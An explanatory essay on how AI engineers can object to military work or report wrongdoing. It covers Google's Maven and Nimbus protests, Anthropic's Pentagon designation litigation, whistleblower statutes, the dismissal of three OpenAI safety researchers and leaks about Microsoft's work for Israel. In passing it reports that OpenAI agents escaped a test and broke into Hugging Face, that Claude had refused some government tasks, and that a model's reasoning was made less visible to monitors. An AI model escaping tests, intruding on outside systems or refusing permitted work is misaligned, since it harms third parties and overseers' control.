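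The best-known success was at Google in 2018. Employees learned that the company was helping with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. About 4,000 signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to withdraw from the project, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. But other companies carried on with Maven, and in February 2025 Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles.

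A more confrontational protest failed in April 2024. Employees held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and California over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and about 20 more soon afterwards, saying they had disrupted work. Some of them said they had only watched or talked to protesters. The organisers took the dismissals to the National Labor Relations Board. Their case was difficult because labour law may not protect employees who object to a customer, and it generally doesn't protect those who occupy offices to do so.

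In 2026 the staff went back to writing letters, which also failed. Lau and Frame report that more than 600 Google employees asked Pichai to turn down classified work for the Pentagon, because they thought such loosely worded terms would do little to restrain what the armed forces did with Google's AI. Google signed anyway. It probably had more to lose by refusing than in 2018. Maven was a small contract that Google could easily give up, but by 2026 seven other companies were joining the same classified networks and the Pentagon had shown what might happen to a supplier that refused.

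Far more researchers seem to disapprove of some military work than refuse to do it. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers in 2019 who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. In the results, published in 2021, 58% strongly opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, while far fewer objected to military logistics. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in 2020 that about three-quarters of 160 American AI professionals felt positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded projects. These results are compatible because people can accept a military customer and still reject a particular weapon. Both surveys predate ChatGPT and the frontier developers' military contracts, so opinion may have changed considerably since. Expressing disapproval is also easier than acting on it, and only about one in 300 of the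 thousands who signed the Maven letter resigned.

### When a company refuses

A company can also be a selective objector, as Anthropic became. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always included the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that later caused the dispute. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while these limits were in place. The limits were purely contractual, since Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or enforce the terms by technical means.

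When the Pentagon demanded in autumn 2025 that Anthropic drop all its restrictions, the company gave up most of them but kept these two. Its reasons resembled both of the engineer's possible objections. It thought Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, a problem that better technology might fix. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

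Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026 and gave him three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Amodei answered publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. The formal designations followed on March 3 under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

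| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" information technology |
| Court | Federal district court, Northern District of California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
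| First ruling | March 26: blocks the designation for the time being | April 8: refuses to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on nearly all claims | September 25: for the government, 2–1 |
| Position in late November 2026 | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation in force; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

The government mainly argued that it could not depend on a supplier that wanted a say in military operations. Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, wrote a four-page memorandum describing Claude as a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He said that Anthropic had wanted the military to call for permission when it needed an exception, that one of its executives had questioned Claude's use in an operation, and that the company had attacked the Pentagon in the press. He also warned that Anthropic might disable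 or alter the model during a battle. The government later backed away from this claim and argued that a future version might arrive "poisoned".

Anthropic replied that it had no access to Claude once the military had installed it, and that the Pentagon and its contractors tested each new version before using it. Amodei had told the Pentagon that he did not object to the operation. Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for its public views on AI safety.

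Judge Rita Lin agreed, reading section 3252 as aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". She also doubted that officials believed their own warning. Hegseth had considered compelling the company to supply the product he then called a danger, and the day after the designation Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had failed to give it a hearing beforehand. The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for the wider ban on contractors. Anthropic lost one claim, that the president had violated the separation of powers, and Lin confirmed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked.

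The D.C. Circuit had seemed less receptive from the start. In the April order, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of military technology during a war. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that in the September decision, Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, and that section 4713 requires no bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's statement that it had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions". The majority also rejected the free-speech claim. Because the Pentagon had kept doing business with Anthropic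 through years of public advocacy, the majority concluded that it acted because of the contract dispute.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious tampering, so it should cover only deceptive or subversive acts of the same kind. Otherwise the government could designate any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction it dislikes. National Law Review gives the example of a software company, which might qualify for designation because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

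The two courts could reach different results partly because the statutes differ, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. But they also disagree about why the government acted, which the statutes' wording can't explain. The majority's reasoning also has a gap, because it relied on restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, while the dispute had been about contract terms that Anthropic could not enforce technically. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court also cited occasions when Claude had refused government tasks, although Anthropic later resolved those problems. The Pentagon's worry has some basis, because a developer can train a model to decline tasks and the customer may not discover every refusal in testing, but this is true of every developer, including those the Pentagon hired instead.

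Anthropic sought a rehearing on October 13, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request in a brief, writing that the Pentagon had reached its conclusion first and found the reasons later (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*).

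In March, staff of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, which they signed in their personal capacities, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They publicly defended a competitor's right to refuse work that their own employers were willing to do, without disclosing any secrets.

Neither ruling makes an individual's refusal illegal. The statutes concern what the government buys, and an engineer who declines a task has not sabotaged anything. The D.C. Circuit's decision could still affect her indirectly. Before 2026, staff who objected to one use could ask their employer to exclude it from the contract. If the employer agreed, they would not have had to refuse individually. An employer that agrees now risks losing its military business, and perhaps its sales to other military contractors.

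## Reporting wrongdoing through protected channels

The United States has no general law that protects private-sector employees who report danger. Instead, it has narrower laws that each specify who may report, what they may report and which officials they may tell. An engineer may be protected if she sends a warning to an inspector general, but lose her job if she sends the same warning to a safety researcher she trusts. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that most state laws protect only reports of legal violations, while many of the risks that worry AI staff involve conduct that isn't illegal yet.

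### California's rules for AI staff

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers may not punish a "covered employee" for certain reports, or use a contract or policy to prevent those reports. The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above her, or another covered employee with power to investigate or fix the problem. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act's transparency rules, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a "catastrophic risk".

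Both quoted terms that define her position are narrow. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes a covered employee as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes someone who tests models for dangerous abilities, but probably not an engineer who adapts a model for a customer, even if she is the first to notice a problem.

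A catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also contribute in a particular way, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or by evading its developer's control. A targeting model that causes many mistaken strikes, each killing five people, would not meet the threshold. The definition also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, so it doesn't cover a lawful strike, however many people die. This exclusion limits only the meaning of catastrophic risk, so an engineer could still argue that a particular use was unlawful, or report that her employer had published false statements about its safety tests.

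Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. They must send the reporting employee monthly updates and give their officers and directors quarterly summaries, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use this internal channel, according to the bill digest published by CalMatters.

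An older statute, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, will help the targeting engineer more often. It protects any employee in the state who reports a suspected violation of state or federal law to a government agency or a superior. If her manager falsified test results before sending them to the Pentagon, she doesn't need to show any risk of catastrophe. Under either law, she must show that her report contributed to her punishment. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her even without the report.

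### Showing trade secrets to an official or a lawyer

Evidence of wrongdoing often contains trade secrets. Section 1833(b) of Title 18 (official text on GovInfo) gives a person immunity under federal and state trade secret law if she discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers secrets disclosed in a court filing under seal. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality contracts. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1833*, an employer that doesn't can't collect extra damages or legal fees from the employee under the federal trade secrets statute.

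The immunity lets an engineer show her own lawyer a confidential test report before she decides what to do. It doesn't stop her employer from firing her, and it doesn't permit her to break into files she isn't allowed to open. It also doesn't change the laws on classified information or exports, so a lawyer without a clearance can't read a classified document just because he is her lawyer. The immunity covers only suspected illegality, so it wouldn't apply if she thinks the model is dangerous but lawful.

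### Employees of defence contractors

For someone working on a Pentagon contract, the main protection is section 4701 of Title 10. It covers employees of contractors and subcontractors who reasonably believe they have evidence of one of the following:

- gross mismanagement of a Pentagon contract, or gross waste of the department's money;
- an abuse of authority or a violation of law related to such a contract;
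- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

An employee of an AI developer with a Pentagon contract may report wrongdoing to a member of Congress, a congressional committee, an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office, the Pentagon officials who oversee the contract, law enforcement or a court. She may also report it to someone at the company responsible for dealing with misconduct. If the company punishes her, she has three years to complain to the Pentagon's inspector general. The Pentagon can order the company to reinstate and compensate her. If the Pentagon refuses or takes too long, she can sue in federal court.

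How well this works for the targeting engineer depends on her complaint. If her employer hid a high error rate from the Pentagon, she has a strong case. If the Pentagon knows the error rate and accepts it, she would have to rely on the danger to the public, and Congress probably didn't have people near a foreign battlefield in mind. If she believes that no machine should rank people for killing, section 4701 doesn't help her, because she isn't reporting mismanagement, illegality or the kind of danger it describes.

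A lawyer should also check what sort of agreement the employer signed. Section 4701 refers to contracts and grants, but the Pentagon buys many prototypes through "other transaction" agreements, which federal law distinguishes from both. The Pentagon announced OpenAI's 2025 award as an "other transaction" agreement.

An employee who knows that her company cheated the government may also be able to use the False Claims Act, which lets her sue on the government's behalf, initially under seal, and receive part of any money recovered. The Act forbids retaliation. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) suggests that exaggerated claims about what a company's AI does, known as "AI washing", could be the basis for a suit under the Act.

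### When the work serves an intelligence agency

Section 4701 does not apply to a disclosure by a contractor's employee if it concerns an intelligence agency's activities or if she discovered the information while serving such an agency. This exception could easily affect people who work on targeting, because the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has run parts of Project Maven, belongs to both the Pentagon and the intelligence community.

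Such an employee can use the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. It covers an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse, violation of law or deficiency in an intelligence activity that involves classified information. It excludes differences of opinion about public policy. She submits the complaint to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general doesn't find it credible, she can go to the committees herself, but she must first tell the inspector general and follow the agency's directions for contacting them securely.

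Later laws forbid retaliation against these employees, including by revoking their security clearances. But the executive branch handles most enforcement, so they generally can't ask a jury to decide whether their employer retaliated.

The route also depends on officials who may have reasons to delay. In 2019 an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it from Congress after the Justice Department advised that it didn't meet the legal definition of an urgent concern. Congress received the complaint only after the inspector general had told the committees that it existed and the matter had become a public dispute.

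### The securities regulator

Securities law can apply to conduct that is otherwise legal, because a company may not mislead investors about it. Anyone can report a suspected violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays rewards of 10% to 30% of the money collected in successful cases with penalties above $1 million. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act protects people from retaliation only if they have already reported to the SEC. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud internally.

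The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that a former Google employee had used this channel to complain about military AI. The former employee alleged that in 2024 Google staff helped an Israeli military contractor use the company's Gemini model to analyse drone footage. Google's published principles ruled out AI for weapons at the time, so the former employee argued that the company had misled investors. Google denied breaking its policies and said the customer's use of its AI was too small to be meaningful. The allegations remain unproven. The argument depended on the weapons pledge, and after Google dropped it in February 2025, the same help would have been much harder to describe as deception.

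### What a confidentiality agreement can't forbid

A non-disclosure agreement is a promise to keep information secret, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids even criticism that reveals nothing confidential. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Sayidali and colleagues describe how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused in 2024, risking nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns.

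Confidentiality agreements restrict whistleblowing less than many employees think. An SEC rule forbids anyone, including a private company, from using one to stop people from contacting the agency. Federal procurement rules bar contractors from using one to stop staff from reporting waste, fraud or abuse to authorised investigators. SB 53 has a similar ban for covered employees. The agreement that people sign to receive classified information also preserves their statutory whistleblower rights, although those rights only allow them to tell certain people.

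Outside these exceptions, the promise is usually still binding. An engineer who can lawfully send a document to the SEC can still be sued for giving the same document to a friend at another company.

### Europe's wider protection and its military gap

The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers more people than the American laws, including self-employed workers, trainees and former staff. They can report breaches of EU law in many areas if they reasonably believe the information is true. Companies with at least 50 workers must provide an internal channel, but people can go directly to a public authority instead. They may also go public in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. If an employer penalizes someone who has reported, it must prove that it had a reason other than the report.

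Since August 2, 2026, the Directive has also protected people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act. But the AI Act does not apply to systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Directive leaves national security to individual countries and doesn't override rules on classified information. It also excludes breaches of procurement rules that involve defence, unless other EU law covers them.

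Suppose an engineer in Paris finds that her employer hid a serious safety problem in its general-purpose model. She can report it to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises such models. She can't rely on the same protection if the problem exists only in a version built for an army. If both versions have the problem, she may be able to report it in the civilian one, provided she leaves out anything classified. An engineer in San Francisco gets little protection from the Directive, because the national laws that implement it mainly bind employers in Europe.

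### The pending American bill

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with colleagues from both parties. The bill, written for AI workers, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report certain kinds of problems.

An "AI security vulnerability" is a failure or lapse in security that could let someone, including a foreign entity, acquire advanced AI technology "by theft or other means". Poorly guarded model weights are the obvious example. The definition concerns outsiders gaining access, so it doesn't cover a model that escapes its test environment.

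An "AI violation" is a breach of federal law related to AI, or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. A model's escape could be such a danger, but this part of the definition covers only the failure to respond to it, and an employee who gives the first warning does so before anyone has had a chance to respond. A court might well protect her anyway, because she only needs to reasonably believe there was a violation, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding the danger to the definition.

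The bill has no casualty threshold and no exclusion for lawful federal activity, so it would help a targeting engineer more than SB 53 does. It would protect her reports to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, a member or committee of Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to act. The list does not include journalists or private evaluators. The bill protects only a "lawful act" of reporting, so an engineer who sent classified files to someone without a clearance would probably lose protection.

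A worker who won her case would get her job back, double back pay and compensation that includes legal costs. Her employer couldn't make her waive these rights or go to arbitration first. Legal 500 puts the deadline for filing a claim at six years, but the bill also bars a lawsuit more than three years after the worker knew or should have known the relevant facts. She would also have to complain to the Labor Department before suing, and the procedure the bill borrows for this normally allows only 90 days.

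In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to Sayidali and colleagues. In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Legal 500 reports that the bill was still pending on November 5. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked efforts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Congress was still working on the defence bill at the end of November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Unless Grassley's bill passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

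### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Their case shows how uncertain the rules are for staff who talk to outside evaluators.

In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of losing control of AI, examine its records. The fullest account of what followed is a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI put Korbak on the team working with METR. METR hired Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at another safety organisation, Redwood Research, to help analyse the records. Korbak messaged him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging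 app.

Today's leading models write out much of their reasoning before they answer, which lets people check it for signs of misbehaviour. Balesni wanted companies to agree not to build designs that hide this reasoning. He said that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the idea with Greenblatt and that he had removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it.

On September 1, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt. California generally bars employers from demanding access to personal accounts, but makes an exception for material relevant to an investigation of misconduct. About a week later, OpenAI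 called the three to separate meetings at the same time and fired them.

OpenAI first said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", The Standard reported. In an October 9 statement, which Financial Express printed in full, it added that it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, and that it does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns. The company later referred to a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. It told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals.

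The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. They and Greenblatt also deny being The Information's source. Korbak wrote that OpenAI put "nothing" in writing and told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

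OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and that she had asked it to remove the access nearly a year earlier. She also said that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she immediately told the executive. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself wasn't the problem, so it is unclear what the problem was.

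In an open letter on October 8, the three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators and to preserve its ability to monitor models. They also asked for clear rules on working with outside organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a commentary mostly sceptical of the company, thezvi observes that OpenAI would have expressed support whether or not it meant it.

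Later that month OpenAI announced that it had tried out embedding researchers from METR and Redwood. METR said the company had redacted some of the findings it could share. Twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on October 29, asking it to promise not to fire staff who share safety information and to answer 11 sets of questions by November 13. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they also raised a separate case in the letter, in which two employees had warned executives months before the July attack that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly. OpenAI does not appear to have published an answer to the letter.

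The public evidence doesn't establish why OpenAI fired the three. They had openly criticised AI companies for weeks and kept their jobs, which makes it less likely that public criticism alone was the reason. But a company with a clear case could have told each of them in writing which information they had mishandled. Both sides may be partly right, since OpenAI could have authorised Korbak to talk to METR but forbidden him to use Signal to do so. The deleted messages might have shown whether anyone shared secrets, so their absence weakens both OpenAI's case and the researchers' defence.

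### Does any law protect sharing with an evaluator?

An employee who shares information with her employer's permission isn't leaking and doesn't need a whistleblower law to protect her. But if the permission is vague or she goes beyond it, none of the American laws above clearly protects her.

| Law | Best argument for sharing with a private evaluator | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A safety tester is warning about a catastrophic risk | Private evaluators are not on the list of recipients |
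| 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b) | The evaluator will pass the secret to an official, so she is telling the government "indirectly" | She must act solely to report or investigate suspected illegality; no protection against dismissal |
| 10 U.S.C. § 4701 | The evaluator could alert the Pentagon to a danger | Private evaluators are not on the list of recipients |
| Securities law | The evaluator can help her understand the evidence | Protects reports to the SEC and, at public companies, some internal ones |
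| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | The company is ignoring a serious danger | Not yet law, and private evaluators are not on the list of recipients |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government, is part of the Commerce Department, so a covered employee could plausibly report to it as a "federal authority" under SB 53. California passed laws in September 2026 to certify independent evaluators and register AI auditors, but certification would not by itself put an evaluator on SB 53's list of those who can receive protected reports.

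The OpenAI researchers' best legal argument may therefore concern what they said inside the company. Korbak had complained to colleagues that METR wouldn't get enough access, and Balesni had taken his proposal to a board member and a senior executive. Both worked on safety and might count as covered employees. They would have to show that they had warned of a specific and substantial danger and that those warnings contributed to their dismissal. The first is harder to show if they were mainly discussing what future models might do. If they showed both, OpenAI would need strong proof that it would have fired them anyway for how they handled information.

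For now, the most reliable protection is written permission. Under its October agreement, Anthropic gives METR's staff "employee-like access" and tells its own employees to share information with them, except in categories such as model architecture. An Anthropic employee can look up what she may tell METR, though she would still need the company's approval to discuss the excluded subjects.

### A check to make before reporting

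Someone advising the engineer could work through these steps in order:

1. **Identify the wrong.** Ask whether she has evidence of a broken law, a false statement, mismanagement or a specific danger. If her objection is purely moral, she should consider refusing the work instead, since whistleblower laws probably won't protect her.
2. **Find out whether anything is classified.** If it might be, she should leave it where it is and describe the problem in general terms until she reaches someone cleared to hear the rest.
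3. **Establish which laws cover her.** This depends on her job, her location, whether she is an employee or a contractor, and whether her work serves the Pentagon or an intelligence agency.
4. **Choose a recipient named in one of those laws.** Where two laws apply, a recipient on both lists is safest.
5. **Consult a lawyer before copying or sending anything.** If the matter is classified, the lawyer needs the right clearance and permission before hearing the details.
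6. **Send only what the report needs.** Often she can say where a document is and let investigators obtain it.
7. **Keep a dated record and watch the deadlines.** The record should show what she reported, to whom, and how her employer reacted, without containing secret material itself.

The usual mistake at step 4 is to report to the person most likely to understand the problem instead of the person the law names. A respected safety researcher may understand a test result faster than an inspector, but an insider who tells the researcher may not be legally protected.

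Some whistleblowers also take more documents than they need. Mary Cafasso suspected that her employer, a General Dynamics unit that made military communications equipment, was cheating the government. She copied almost 11 gigabytes of files, including trade secrets and other sensitive material, to support a lawsuit under the False Claims Act. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics* (2011), a federal appeals court upheld a judgment against her for breaking her confidentiality agreement. The court thought public policy might protect a whistleblower who takes documents reasonably related to her claim, but not one who copies so much so indiscriminately.

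Mistakes with classified material are the most dangerous, because good intentions don't make an unauthorised disclosure lawful. Members of Congress can receive some classified information because of their office, but their staff need clearances, and ordinary email isn't secure. An engineer who emails a secret table of targeting errors to her senator may have committed a crime, even if the law names senators as recipients. She could instead call the office, say that she has a classified concern about a Pentagon contract, and ask how to deliver it securely.

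## Telling the press or the public about military AI

Almost no American whistleblower laws list journalists among the people an employee may tell. An engineer who gives a reporter her employer's military contract therefore has to rely on other protections, if any exist. Her risk depends mainly on whether the document contains company secrets or national secrets.

### Leaking a company's secrets

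If an employee gives a reporter a military AI contract that reveals nothing about national defence that the government keeps secret, her main risks are dismissal and a lawsuit for breaking her confidentiality agreement. If the contract contains trade secrets, such as prices, her employer can also sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, and a court can add a penalty of up to twice the damages if she acted wilfully and maliciously. The Act's immunity for showing trade secrets to an official or a lawyer doesn't extend to reporters.

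Prosecution is less likely. Taking a trade secret is a federal crime only if the person intends it to economically benefit someone other than its owner, which describes a sale to a competitor much better than an unpaid leak to a newspaper. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that employees don't break the main federal computer-crime law by misusing files they are allowed to open. California's computer-crime law is stricter. A federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Christensen* (2015) that it can apply to someone who has valid access but takes data without permission.

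The law protects journalists who publish leaks much better than it protects their sources. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who had broadcast an illegally recorded phone call on a matter of public concern, because he had no part in recording it. The ruling did not protect whoever made the recording. California also makes it hard for a company to find a source through the press. In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), a state appeals court stopped Apple from doing this to find out who had leaked its product plans to two websites. But an employer can often identify the source from its own records of who opened the file.

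### How Microsoft's work for Israel became public

Two sets of disclosures in 2025 show what a leak about a military customer can achieve. Early that year, +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft* drew on commercial records from Israel's Defense Ministry and files from Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary, some of which Drop Site News had obtained. By March 2024, the army's monthly use of AI services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, was 64 times what it had been just before the war in Gaza. The services included OpenAI's GPT-4. The records didn't show what army units used them for. In May 2025, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

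On August 6, The Guardian, +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call published a second investigation, based on internal Microsoft documents that The Guardian had obtained and interviews with 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, Unit 8200, Israel's electronic surveillance agency, kept recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. The documents suggested that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, but didn't show how much of it belonged to the unit. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza, while others said the project had saved Israeli lives. Microsoft said it hadn't known of any such surveillance, and the Israeli military denied that Microsoft stored or processed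 data for it.

A source at Microsoft who passed on company files risked losing her job and being sued, while an intelligence officer who described a secret operation also risked prison.

Microsoft (2025) announced on August 15 that its standard terms forbid such use and that the law firm Covington & Burling would investigate. On September 25 the company's president, Brad Smith (2025), told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the evidence supported parts of The Guardian's report and that Microsoft had switched off some storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. He thanked the newspaper because some of its sources were outside Microsoft and had information the company could not look up without breaking its privacy commitments to customers. If a Microsoft engineer had reported the same suspicion internally, the company might not have confirmed it, since its investigators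 would not have opened the customer's files.

Rights groups then urged Microsoft to suspend other business that contributed to abuses, in a joint letter described in Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025). The Irish Council for Civil Liberties also complained about Microsoft to Ireland's data protection regulator, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland*.

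The final report, Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, left Covington's findings unchanged. In it, Microsoft promised closer checks before national security contracts and described a new anonymous channel for staff who worry about how customers use its technology. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) points out that nobody had examined the data, so the report couldn't settle what the military did with it. The head of Microsoft Israel left after an internal inquiry into the subsidiary's work for the ministry. The leak changed what Microsoft was willing to supply, but it may not have affected the surveillance much, since The Guardian's sources said Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon.

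### What the Espionage Act requires

The Espionage Act of 1917 applies once a document relates to national defence. Section 793, the part of the U.S. Code's *Espionage Act* that prosecutors use against most leakers, allows up to ten years in prison for each offence. For an insider, the elements are these:

1. She has the material. Subsection (d) covers people who hold it lawfully and subsection (e) covers people who don't. An engineer with a clearance comes under (d) at her desk, but if she takes a copy home, prosecutors can use (e). It is then a crime for her wilfully to keep the copy, even if nobody asks for it back.
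2. The material is national defense information: closely held, and potentially damaging to the United States or useful to an enemy if it gets out.
3. If she passes on "information", as opposed to a document or another object, she has reason to believe that it "could be used to the injury" of the country or "to the advantage of any foreign nation".
4. She acts wilfully, which means she knows what she is doing and intends to do something the law forbids.
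5. The recipient is "not entitled to receive it". A reporter without a clearance never is.

Prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone suffered harm, that she took money or that she dealt with a foreign country.

Section 794 of the U.S. Code, *Gathering or delivering defense information to aid foreign government*, covers spying. The material must go, directly or indirectly, to a foreign government, a foreign faction or military force, or someone who represents one. The accused must also intend, or have reason to believe, that it "is to be used" against the United States or to another nation's advantage. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment, or death in a few circumstances. A foreign newspaper does not ordinarily represent a foreign government, so giving it a document normally leads to a charge under section 793. Publishing military information in wartime, intending it to reach the enemy,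 is a separate offence.

The third element of section 793 rarely protects someone who only wants to inform the public. Suppose the engineer tells a reporter that the targeting system often mistakes decoys for real missile launchers, because she wants Congress to stop the military from using it. She knows that opposing armies read newspapers and could build more decoys, so she has reason to believe that a foreign nation could use the information to its advantage, even though she hopes none will. The nation can be any foreign nation, including an ally, and prosecutors don't need to prove that the United States would lose anything.

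If she hands over the error table itself, her position is worse. Courts have generally applied the "reason to believe" phrase only to information passed on in other forms, such as conversation, so for a document the prosecution can rely on wilfulness alone.

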